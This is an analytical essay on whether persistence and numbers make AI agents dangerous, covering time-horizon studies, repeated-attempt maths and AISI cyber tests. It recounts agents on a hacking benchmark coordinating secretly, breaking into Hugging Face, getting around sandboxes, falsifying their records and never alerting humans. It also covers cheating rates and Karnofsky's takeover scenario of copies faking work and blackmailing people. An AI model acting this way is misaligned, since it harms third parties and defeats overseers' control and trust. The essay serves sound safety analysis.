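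Hamilton found no sign that larger models have a lower *κ*, but he compared only a few models and the estimates were noisy. People may do better because they learn a job as they work on it, while a language model's weights stay the same throughout. This would fit the critics' view that current models lack an important ability. But a mix of easier and harder tasks can also produce a falling risk of failure, even if the agent learns nothing. As tasks get longer, the remaining successes come increasingly from the kinds of work the agent is good at, so the average risk falls.

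METR's results for single tasks suggest that this mixing is large. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. So GPT-5's failures at this length came largely from particular tasks it could not do, and only partly from random slips.

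Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, although under the half-life model a 30-minute task contains 15 times as many chances to fail as a 2-minute task. An AI model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. This may explain some of the rapid early growth in horizons.

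### Horizons in everyday work

METR's original tasks are clearly specified and marked automatically, unlike most office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use of AI. At 80% success, the internal horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after an adjustment. The extrapolated horizons were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Faisal reports that, in the same week, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did worse on work its employees assigned than on METR's original tasks.

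This is a serious problem for anyone who uses METR's chart to predict when AI will replace office workers. Part of the gap, though, may come from the 80% threshold. If 15% of requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password or an instruction that nobody could follow, the agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. In the half-life model, that cuts the 80% horizon of an agent with a ten-hour half-life from 3.2 hours to about 52 minutes. If 20% of requests fail regardless of length, the 80% horizon is zero, even for an agent that often completes week-long projects.

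METR found a similar weakness when it included open-ended tasks. It asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the results good enough. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year ago was clearly below the bar. METR has too few such tasks to say how fast the models are improving at this kind of work.

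### Unreliable agents and consistent mistakes

Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ in reliability. One may succeed at the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time, while another succeeds at a different 70 in each round. People can learn which tasks to trust the first agent with, but they can't predict which ones the second will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) proposes 12 measures to capture such differences. They cover whether an agent behaves the same way in repeated runs, copes with small changes to its instructions, gives warning when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe harm when it does. In tests of 14 models on two benchmarks, large recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

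The way an agent fails also affects how dangerous it would be over a long run. An agent that loses track of its aim may break things by accident, but it is unlikely to carry out a complicated plan. An agent that steadily pursues the wrong aim may carry one out. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study from Anthropic's research fellowship, tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models reason for longer. It gave models the same problems repeatedly and split their error into two parts:

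$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the part of the error that remains in the average of many attempts, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. In the study, "incoherence" means variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one whose mistakes cancel out on average has an incoherence of 1.

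The models became less coherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy problems but usually not on hard ones. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of an unintended goal.

The measurements are useful, but they don't fully support that conclusion. Incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If squared bias falls from 0.08 to 0.01 and variance falls from 0.02 to 0.01, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. Models also tend to reason longer on hard problems, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate. Finally, inconsistent exam answers are only indirect evidence of how an agent with tools and a goal behaves, and OpenAI's agents were coherent enough to break into Hugging Face in July 2026.

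The split between bias and variance is most useful for predicting when another attempt will help. If an agent's errors vary between attempts, a later attempt may avoid them, but more attempts won't help if it makes the same mistake every time.

### The mathematics of repeated attempts

Suppose that an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others. It fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

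$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a success probability of *p* = 0.001, a single attempt almost always fails. The chance of at least one success is 10% in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000, and 95% in 3,000. A person would be very unlikely to try 3,000 times, but an agent's operator can start all the attempts at once and have the results in roughly the time that one takes.

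Brown and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Monkeys*. On a benchmark of real programming bugs, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% with one attempt at each bug and 56% with 250. At the time, the best single-attempt score for any system was 43%, so a weaker model with enough attempts outperformed a stronger one given a single attempt.

The gain was large, but much smaller than the formula gives if every fault is equally difficult. A 15.9% chance on every fault would have produced a score of 58% after five attempts and nearly 100% after 250. The model had a good chance on some faults and almost none on others, so most later attempts went to problems it had already solved or was never likely to solve.

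GPT-5's results near its horizon would produce the same effect. Suppose it always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest. Five attempts raise the share it solves at least once from 50% to 66%, and no number of attempts can raise that share above 67%. If it had a 50% chance on every task, five attempts would solve 97%. But six failures do not prove that the model cannot do a task. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail six times in a row about three times in four, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

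### Recognising the right answer

One correct answer among 1,000 is useful only if someone can find it. Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is:

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With *p* = 0.001 and *f* = 0.01, 1,000 attempts produce on average one right answer and about ten wrong answers that the checker accepts, so only about one accepted answer in eleven is right. This fraction does not depend on the number of attempts. Running the agent for longer therefore produces more accepted answers, but each is no more likely to be right.

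| Chance of success per attempt | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 1% | Checker accepts 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% |

The percentages are the shares of accepted answers that are right. A strong model can work with a poor checker because most of its answers are right anyway, but a weak model needs an excellent one. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument using programming problems with incomplete test suites. The weaker models were more likely to produce wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of attempts let them match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model.

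This is consistent with the results of Brown and colleagues, who counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. Where they had no automatic checker and chose answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, the gains levelled off after a few hundred attempts. Proof assistants are among the most reliable checkers because their kernels accept essentially no false proofs. Even a tiny chance of success is therefore useful, which helps explain why a system such as PSI's could benefit from a three-day run.

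Ordinary software is somewhere in between. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, had a coding agent look for ways to speed up Liquid, a program the company had been refining for 20 years. The agent ran around 120 experiments, and the resulting changes made the program 53% faster. The agent could reject bad ideas because Liquid came with 974 automatic tests and Lütke had given it a script to measure speed. A programmer who ran as many experiments might have found the same improvements, but few would have spent the time. The tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test, so a change could still have broken something else.

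The same formula applies to failures that have consequences. Suppose an intruder succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and a fraction *d* of failed attempts lead the defenders to notice and shut the intruder out. The intruder's chance of succeeding before being shut out is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). With *p* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.01, it is 9%, compared with near certainty if nobody ever notices the intruder. Good detection therefore removes most of the advantage of persistence. It works less well if an agent can try many independent targets, because a defender who notices an attempt on one may not protect the others.

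### Tests with larger token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured how much longer runs help models attack simulated computer networks. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), it gave models a corporate network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and limited the number of tokens each run could use. The first three rows below come from that paper or the institute's April 2026 follow-up, and the last comes from the follow-up.

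| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 |

Across the models, each tenfold increase in tokens added a roughly constant number of steps, with no sign of levelling off by 100 million tokens. Going from 10 million to 100 million produced gains of up to 59%, and the person running the test needed only a larger budget, not more skill. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. If that rate held, the chance of at least one complete success would be about two in three over three attempts and 97% over ten.

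These results support the persistence claim more directly than METR's horizons do, because they vary run time while the model stays the same. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so *d* in the notation above was zero. On a second network, which imitated an industrial control system, the best models in the March tests averaged fewer than two steps out of seven, even with the larger budget.

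### Whether an older model can catch up

Extra run time can make up for a small difference between models. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps when it had ten times as many tokens, and its successor, Mythos Preview, was about six steps ahead when both had the same number of tokens. If the trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to match Mythos Preview at 100 million.

A larger difference is much harder to make up. GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens. Even if each tenfold increase in tokens raised its score by 59%, the largest gain in the tests, it would need about 6,000 times as many to reach the 9.8 steps that Opus 4.6 completed with 10 million. It would probably need far more, or never get there, if some steps required knowledge or skills it lacked.

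Under the half-life model, the gap widens with longer tasks because the average number of attempts needed for a success is 1 divided by the chance of success, or 2 to the power *t*/*T*<sub>50</sub>. Suppose an old model has a ten-hour horizon and a new one has a 40-hour horizon, which would make it about seven months newer at the current doubling rate. On a 40-hour task, the old model needs 16 attempts on average and the new one needs two. On an 80-hour task, the old model needs 256 and the new one needs four. With Hamilton's falling risk, the old model would need about 20 attempts at the 80-hour task, so it could compete on longer tasks, but it would still fall further behind as the tasks grew.

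This weakens one version of the persistence claim, in which any model becomes dangerous if it runs long enough. More run time helps a model that already has some ability. It can make a rare success likely, but it does little for an agent whose chance of success is one in a billion. The same effect means that a safety test with a small token budget can seriously underestimate what the model would do for an operator who can pay for more tokens.

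### What long runs cost

The Claude agents that worked on Anthropic's supervision project cost roughly $22 an hour to run. At that rate, one agent running continuously for a year would cost about $200,000, and 1,000 agents running for a week would cost nearly $4 million. Running costs vary a great deal between models and tasks, but work on this scale is expensive enough that someone has to either approve the spending or fail to notice it.

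Failed attempts make long tasks even more expensive. The next table shows the average total cost of reaching a first success, assuming that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. It also assumes that an agent with a ten-hour horizon costs $20 for every hour the task would take a person, and that the person costs $100 an hour.

| Length of task for a person | Cost of the person | Agent, constant risk | Agent, falling risk (*κ* = 0.7) |
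|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $1,000 | $400 | $400 |
| 20 hours | $2,000 | $1,600 | $1,200 |
| 40 hours | $4,000 | $12,800 | $5,000 |
| 80 hours | $8,000 | $410,000 | $31,000 |

The agent is cheaper for tasks up to roughly twice its horizon on the first curve, and for somewhat longer tasks on the second. Beyond those lengths, it becomes much more expensive. On the first curve, halving the price of computing would raise the limit from about 23 hours to 33, while doubling the horizon would raise it to 46.

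The table also leaves out the cost of checking. If a person has to spend one hour reviewing every five hours' worth of the agent's work, the review adds $20 per hour of task, as much as the computing. Cheaper chips don't reduce this cost. Companies therefore have good reason to prefer short tasks or tasks with automatic tests, which are also the tasks agents do best. An operator who doesn't care about the damage from failed attempts can skip the review and pay only for the computing.

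Epoch AI estimates 4.6-fold growth in the capacity for running agents in the year to mid-2026. With that growth, an operator whose share of the total stayed constant could make 4.6 times as many attempts a year later. For a problem with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt, going from 1,000 attempts to 4,600 raises the chance of at least one success from 63% to 99%.

For long tasks, better models help more than extra attempts do. In the half-life model, an agent with a ten-hour horizon averages one success in 16 attempts at a 40-hour task. With 4.6 times as many attempts, it averages one success at a 62-hour task. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year, and an agent would then average one success in 16 attempts at a 400-hour task.

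## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, longer runs took agents further into simulated networks that had no defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. They were taking a test of hacking ability, and many had tasks with no solution. Over several days the agents kept trying, found one another, and attacked Hugging Face to look for information that would help them pass.

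The attack is the best real-world evidence for the claim that persistence alone can make large language models dangerous. But the agents were also skilled, numerous and badly contained, so it is hard to tell how much their persistence contributed.

### A request for help

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, or "flag". OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and gave some of them enough budget to run for days.

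Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the main message board to a single agent whose task was impossible because the flaw it had to use could not reveal the flag. Late on 8 July, after hours of trying, the agent left a request for help in a shared service that the agents used to download software. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

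Within hours, the agents had also worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. But they had read the paper that describes the benchmark, and they expected an automatic scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent the following days looking for ways to get past the check they expected, so the extra time only made their mistake worse.

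### From the message board to Hugging Face

The first agent passed its notes to a newer one that had the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent became the main organiser and sent out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July another agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents discovered flaws that let them read files on Hugging Face's servers and then run their own programs there. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including, at its height, more than 90% of those active on the board.

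According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of the server workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories. They went from the first of these workers to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company at first reported tens of thousands of automated actions. On 20 July OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack.

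In a later timeline, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the attackers took over four and a half days, including roughly two and a half days inside its systems. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds, but only about 25 actions per agent across 700 agents. The true total is probably higher, because the count includes only the actions that investigators could recover. Even so, the record is better evidence of what many agents can do together than of how long any single agent can keep working.

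### Motives and missing warnings

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% of the 100 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

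Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One noted that it was going beyond the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent, however, refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would have meant manipulating a person, although the same agent had found and shared the stolen credentials.

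Across roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it, but they did not look for one. If the agents acted independently, this result would put the chance of any one of them raising the alarm below about one in 400. A conspiracy of 700 people would be much more likely to be exposed, since any member might report it. Most of these agents were copies of one model, so they had little of the variety that makes it likely that someone in a large human group will talk.

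These findings are somewhat uncertain. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and may have exaggerated the agents' teamwork. OpenAI also had the right to redact confidential information. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where the investigators posted *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, objected to its narrow scope and its lack of experiments that removed one possible cause at a time.

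### What one investigator had expected

Cotra has spent years forecasting what AI systems will do. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five assumptions she had made about the attack that turned out to be wrong. Among other things, she had thought that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had launched several helpers. She had assumed that press reports of agents "leaving notes" for one another were garbled accounts of something ordinary, and that the agents wanted to steal answer keys.

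She also had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Organisers looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out and pressed them to try experiments that could end their runs. Finally, she was surprised by how hard the agents worked to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contain at least one command whose recorded form or result is false, although all the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

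Three of the five assumptions were about how many agents took part and how they treated one another. A safety test that runs one agent at a time would have revealed little about either.

### Training models not to give up

OpenAI had already seen a long-running model push past its limits. The day before it disclosed its part in the attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes problems with a model built to work on its own for very long periods. When earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying.

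In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and report its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. But the benchmark's instructions told participants to submit results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead, and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked it, a step on which earlier models gave up.

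This is one of the few direct comparisons between a more persistent model and less persistent ones, and it is some evidence that persistence was the cause. But the new model may also have been better at finding weaknesses, so the comparison does not separate the effect of persistence from the effect of skill.

An unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was behind about 95% of the activity in the July attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. During training, it had sometimes earned rewards for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and OpenAI's later review found that this behaviour became more common as training went on. Agents in training had also been leaving messages for one another since May.

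Breunig (2026), in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, argues that none of this should seem mysterious. He complains that news coverage credited the models with wills of their own and barely mentioned the people who trained them. Laboratories have spent years making agents more persistent, more willing to take the initiative and better at coordinating, because customers dislike a coding agent that gives up. Breunig points to an OpenAI job listing that describes the company's goal as "persistent, proactive intelligence". He finds the channel the agents discovered surprising, but says they had learned in training to divide up work and follow one another's instructions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* gives a similar explanation of the GitHub case, in which a model trained to keep going treated the limits of its sandbox as another obstacle.

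Breunig and OpenAI describe a trained habit, whereas the persistence claim is about running time and numbers. The habit matters to that claim because a model that stops at the first barrier gains nothing from being allowed to run for several days. But a company can change the habit without shortening the runs. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, trained it to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

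### Skill and coordination

The attack required a good deal of hacking skill as well as persistence. The agents found several previously unreported flaws and combined them into working attacks. GPT-4o, which completed an average of fewer than two of the 32 steps in the UK institute's simulated attack, would probably have made no progress in the same amount of time. Other parts of the attack mostly required patience. An agent found the login credentials in a public dataset because it kept looking.

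Coordination also mattered. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. This is a judgement, because they could not run the research model themselves to measure it, but it is consistent with the record of the attack. One agent found the credentials and later a way to read files on the servers, a second reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others then built on it.

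The agents sometimes coordinated badly. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, received no reply and went ahead. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. But the shared notes let the work continue after individual agents had stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems.

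The teamwork therefore supports the part of the persistence claim about numbers more than the part about running time.

### Impossible tasks and careless testing

The tasks strongly pushed the agents toward the attack. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

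Difficulty has a similar effect elsewhere. The podcaster Robert Wiblin quotes a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task once METR had made the task hard enough.

The impossible tasks and persistence together explain the attack. An agent stops when it solves its task or gives up, so only an agent that can do neither will spend days looking for another way to pass.

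Other critics blame the people who ran the test. Newport sees the danger in reckless experiments with agents, and LeCun blamed this attack on badly designed sandboxes. OpenAI's own account gives them plenty of support:

- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
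- On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of that service. It rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
- OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack had ended.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

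In preliminary tests after the attack, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its coding product. Their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level, although they were no less skilled. That reduction may still be too small when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If it had applied to the 1,200 agents on the message board, about 12 would have remained, and it took only one agent to start the board.

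Bad design let the agents reach Hugging Face, but it does not explain why they kept trying to get out. A small gap in a sandbox may do no harm for years if every agent stops when it is blocked. If agents keep looking for a way out for days, somebody has to find the gap before they do.

### Separating the causes

All of these causes were present together in a single attack. To separate their effects, researchers would have to repeat the test inside a sealed copy of the systems involved, changing one condition at a time.

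| Change to the test | If far fewer groups of agents broke in, the attack probably depended on |
|---|---|
| Stop every agent after an hour and erase its notes | Long runs |
| Use an equally skilled model without the persistence training | The trained habit of not giving up |
| Use a weaker model with the same running time | Hacking skill |
| Block all messages between agents | Coordination |
| Launch 20 agents instead of tens of thousands | Numbers |
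| Remove the impossible tasks | Pressure to pass an impossible test |

The third row is the most informative about the persistence claim. If a much weaker model also broke in given the same time, the danger would extend to cheap and widely available models. If it failed no matter how long it ran, persistence would be dangerous only when the agent was also skilled.

OpenAI has published one result close to the first row. Agents that it allowed to reason longer were more likely to join the message board. This is good evidence that running time increased the risk, but not that it was decisive. An agent that runs longer has more chances to come across the growing board, and joining a board is much easier than breaking into a company.

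The two models in the attack provide a rough version of the second row, because they were similar in scale and OpenAI had trained one of them to be especially persistent. Wijk and colleagues received 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol in a search for agents that had used the board. This ratio of almost nine to one is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched with each model. If it launched equal numbers, the research model was almost nine times as likely to join, but if it launched nine times as many agents with the research model, the two were about equally likely.

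A proper experiment would also need many separate groups of agents. The 1,200 agents on the board read one another's messages, and one discovery changed what hundreds of them did next, so they count as a single trial for questions about the group. Repeating that trial would be expensive, and outsiders cannot do it with the original model because OpenAI has deactivated it and locked it away.

The timing suggests that persistence was necessary. About 65 hours passed between the creation of the main message board and the first time an agent ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. The attack would almost certainly not have happened if the test had ended after an hour and left no notes. But time was not enough on its own. The attack also required skilled agents, a way for them to communicate and a sandbox with security flaws. Most of the agents OpenAI launched that week never joined the board.

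### Whether capable agents must break rules

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that agents at Anthropic had also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular each had an incident involving OpenAI's models. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said both were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

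The institute, also known as AISI, has measured how often models cheat in its hacking tests by going outside the task or breaking the rules. Every model it examined tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 475 runs each. The differences are small enough to be chance, so these three rates show no clear change as OpenAI's models became more capable. The institute's monitor may also have missed some cases.

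Claude Opus 4.7 had a lower rate, 9.1%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's conclusion that cheating depends substantially on training methods, including alignment training, and not just on capability. This fits Breunig's argument, since laboratories may be able to remove a habit that their own training produced. But every model cheated some of the time, so the tests don't show whether a capable, persistent agent can learn to always follow the rules.

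The institute counted cheating in individual runs, but the agents in the July attack could recruit one another. A model that behaves well alone might behave differently after reading hundreds of messages from agents that are already cheating. A company that launched 10,000 agents should also expect about 910 of them to cheat, even at a rate of 9.1%.

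## Whether disaster would need superintelligence

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were well short of superintelligence and did limited damage. Whether agents like them could cause a disaster depends partly on how far having many agents can make up for their limited ability. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined Anthropic, made the best-known argument that numbers would be enough.

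### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky made the argument on his blog in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He left aside why AI systems might turn against people and asked only who would win if they did. His case has five premises:

1. A developer builds an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and is no smarter than that.
2. The system costs far more to train than to run, so its owner can run a huge number of copies.
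3. The copies earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to fit more copies onto it.
4. The copies coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity.
5. They obtain servers that people cannot shut down.

Karnofsky assumes that the fourth premise holds "for some weird reason" and considers what would follow. He compares the result to a vast and growing population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach Earth only through the internet. He thinks most people would find that alarming even if nobody on the other planet were a genius.

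To estimate the number of copies, he assumed that training the first such system would take 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The hardware that trained the system could then run it for:

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

That is enough for 300 million copies working for a year each. Karnofsky estimates that this is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. In Wiblin and Harris's 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he was willing to discuss the risk on the assumption that nothing would ever be more capable than a human.

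### The estimate with current figures

A rough version for today's models does not require knowing how large they are. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two, because the program no longer has to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, the training computation could therefore generate:

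$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D \text{ tokens}$$

The largest training sets of 2024 held up to 15 trillion tokens, and the computation used to train on them could generate 45 trillion tokens of output. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a person thinking day and night would get through 53 million tokens in a year. The training computation would therefore support about 860,000 human-equivalents for a year, or perhaps 1.7 million if the later stages of training have doubled that computation.

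This is a few hundred times smaller than Karnofsky's figure, mainly because he assumed a training run 2,000 times larger than the biggest one known. It may still be too high, since chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, and agents use much of their computation to reread earlier text. But AI companies have much more hardware than one training run uses. Aschenbrenner expected the computers available in 2027 to support perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, which would generate 14 trillion tokens a day.

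A million extra workers would make a very large company or a medium-sized army, but they would not rival humanity. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the number of agents would grow from a million to Karnofsky's figure in about four years. Even a million would be hard to pay for in secret, because at the $22 an hour that Anthropic's research agents cost, they would cost about $190 billion a year. A hostile population of that size would therefore have to run on hardware whose owners thought it was doing something else. Karnofsky describes agents that fake ordinary work while using a company's servers as their headquarters.

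### How far today's agents meet the premises

Karnofsky's argument starts from the premise of an AI system that could do nearly any remote job. Current agents do not meet this premise, since even the best models fell short on Epoch AI's own office work. Karnofsky gives good reason to think that a takeover would not require superintelligence, but this does not show that current agents could carry one out, however many there were.

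The evidence on coordination is stronger than it was in 2022. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found one another without being asked to, and none alerted a human in the transcripts that investigators examined. But the agents were after information about a test. A common objection to Karnofsky is that many companies and governments will have AI systems, which will keep one another in check. He replies that this fails if the systems have goals different from ours and are willing to cooperate against us, because the outcome would then depend on the total number of AIs compared with humans. The agents in the July attack all came from one company, so the attack is not evidence that rival companies' models would join forces.

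The agents in July also had no servers beyond human reach, and an outside process probably shut many of them down. Karnofsky suggests ways that agents could avoid this, which include persuading or blackmailing people into renting property for them and making a deal with a government. He also doubts that warning signs would protect us, because in civil wars and revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. OpenAI's staff had a warning on 27 June and let the test continue, so even a working off switch depends on the people in charge of it judging correctly when to use it.

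Karnofsky argues that keeping the number of agents small would not remove the danger. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If human-level software exists and computing power is for sale, one escaped copy could hack or rent a few servers, earn money and make more copies of itself.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, instead argue that AI is so dangerous because its progress will not stop at human level (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). Their example is the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. If other abilities follow that pattern, AI will pass human level too quickly for Karnofsky's scenario to matter much. His argument is most relevant if models level off near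 human ability, that is, if the plateau claim is true.

### A worm with no intelligence

A program that understands nothing and never stops is at the opposite extreme from a human-level worker. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. According to *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026), it infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet, within a day. Many of them collapsed under the load.

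The collapse came from a badly chosen reinfection rate. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but administrators might fake the answer, so Morris made it install another copy one time in seven even when the answer was yes. Machines filled up with copies until they could do nothing else. A person watching would have noticed the mistake within minutes, but the worm had no way to detect it.

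Several things limited the harm. In 1988 the internet mostly connected universities and defence organisations, so few businesses or households were exposed, and some institutions disconnected for days. The worm did not delete files, and it relied on a fixed set of security holes in only two families of computers. Once administrators had closed those holes, it had no way to find others.

A self-copying program keeps spreading if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before someone removes it. A copy that breaks into *b* new machines a day and survives for *L* days leaves *bL* successors. At half a machine a day and ten days of survival, each copy leaves five successors, and the sixth generation has 15,625 copies. If defenders remove each copy within a day, it leaves at most half a successor on average, and the outbreak dies out. During the Morris worm outbreak of 1988, *b*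 was very high for a day, then fell as people closed the holes. An agent that can find new holes could keep *b* high.

Azhar compares that case with today's agents, which can combine what people have written about networks and security and act on it over long periods. He notes that OpenAI alone has identified six incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face. Far more of daily life also depends on the internet now than in 1988.

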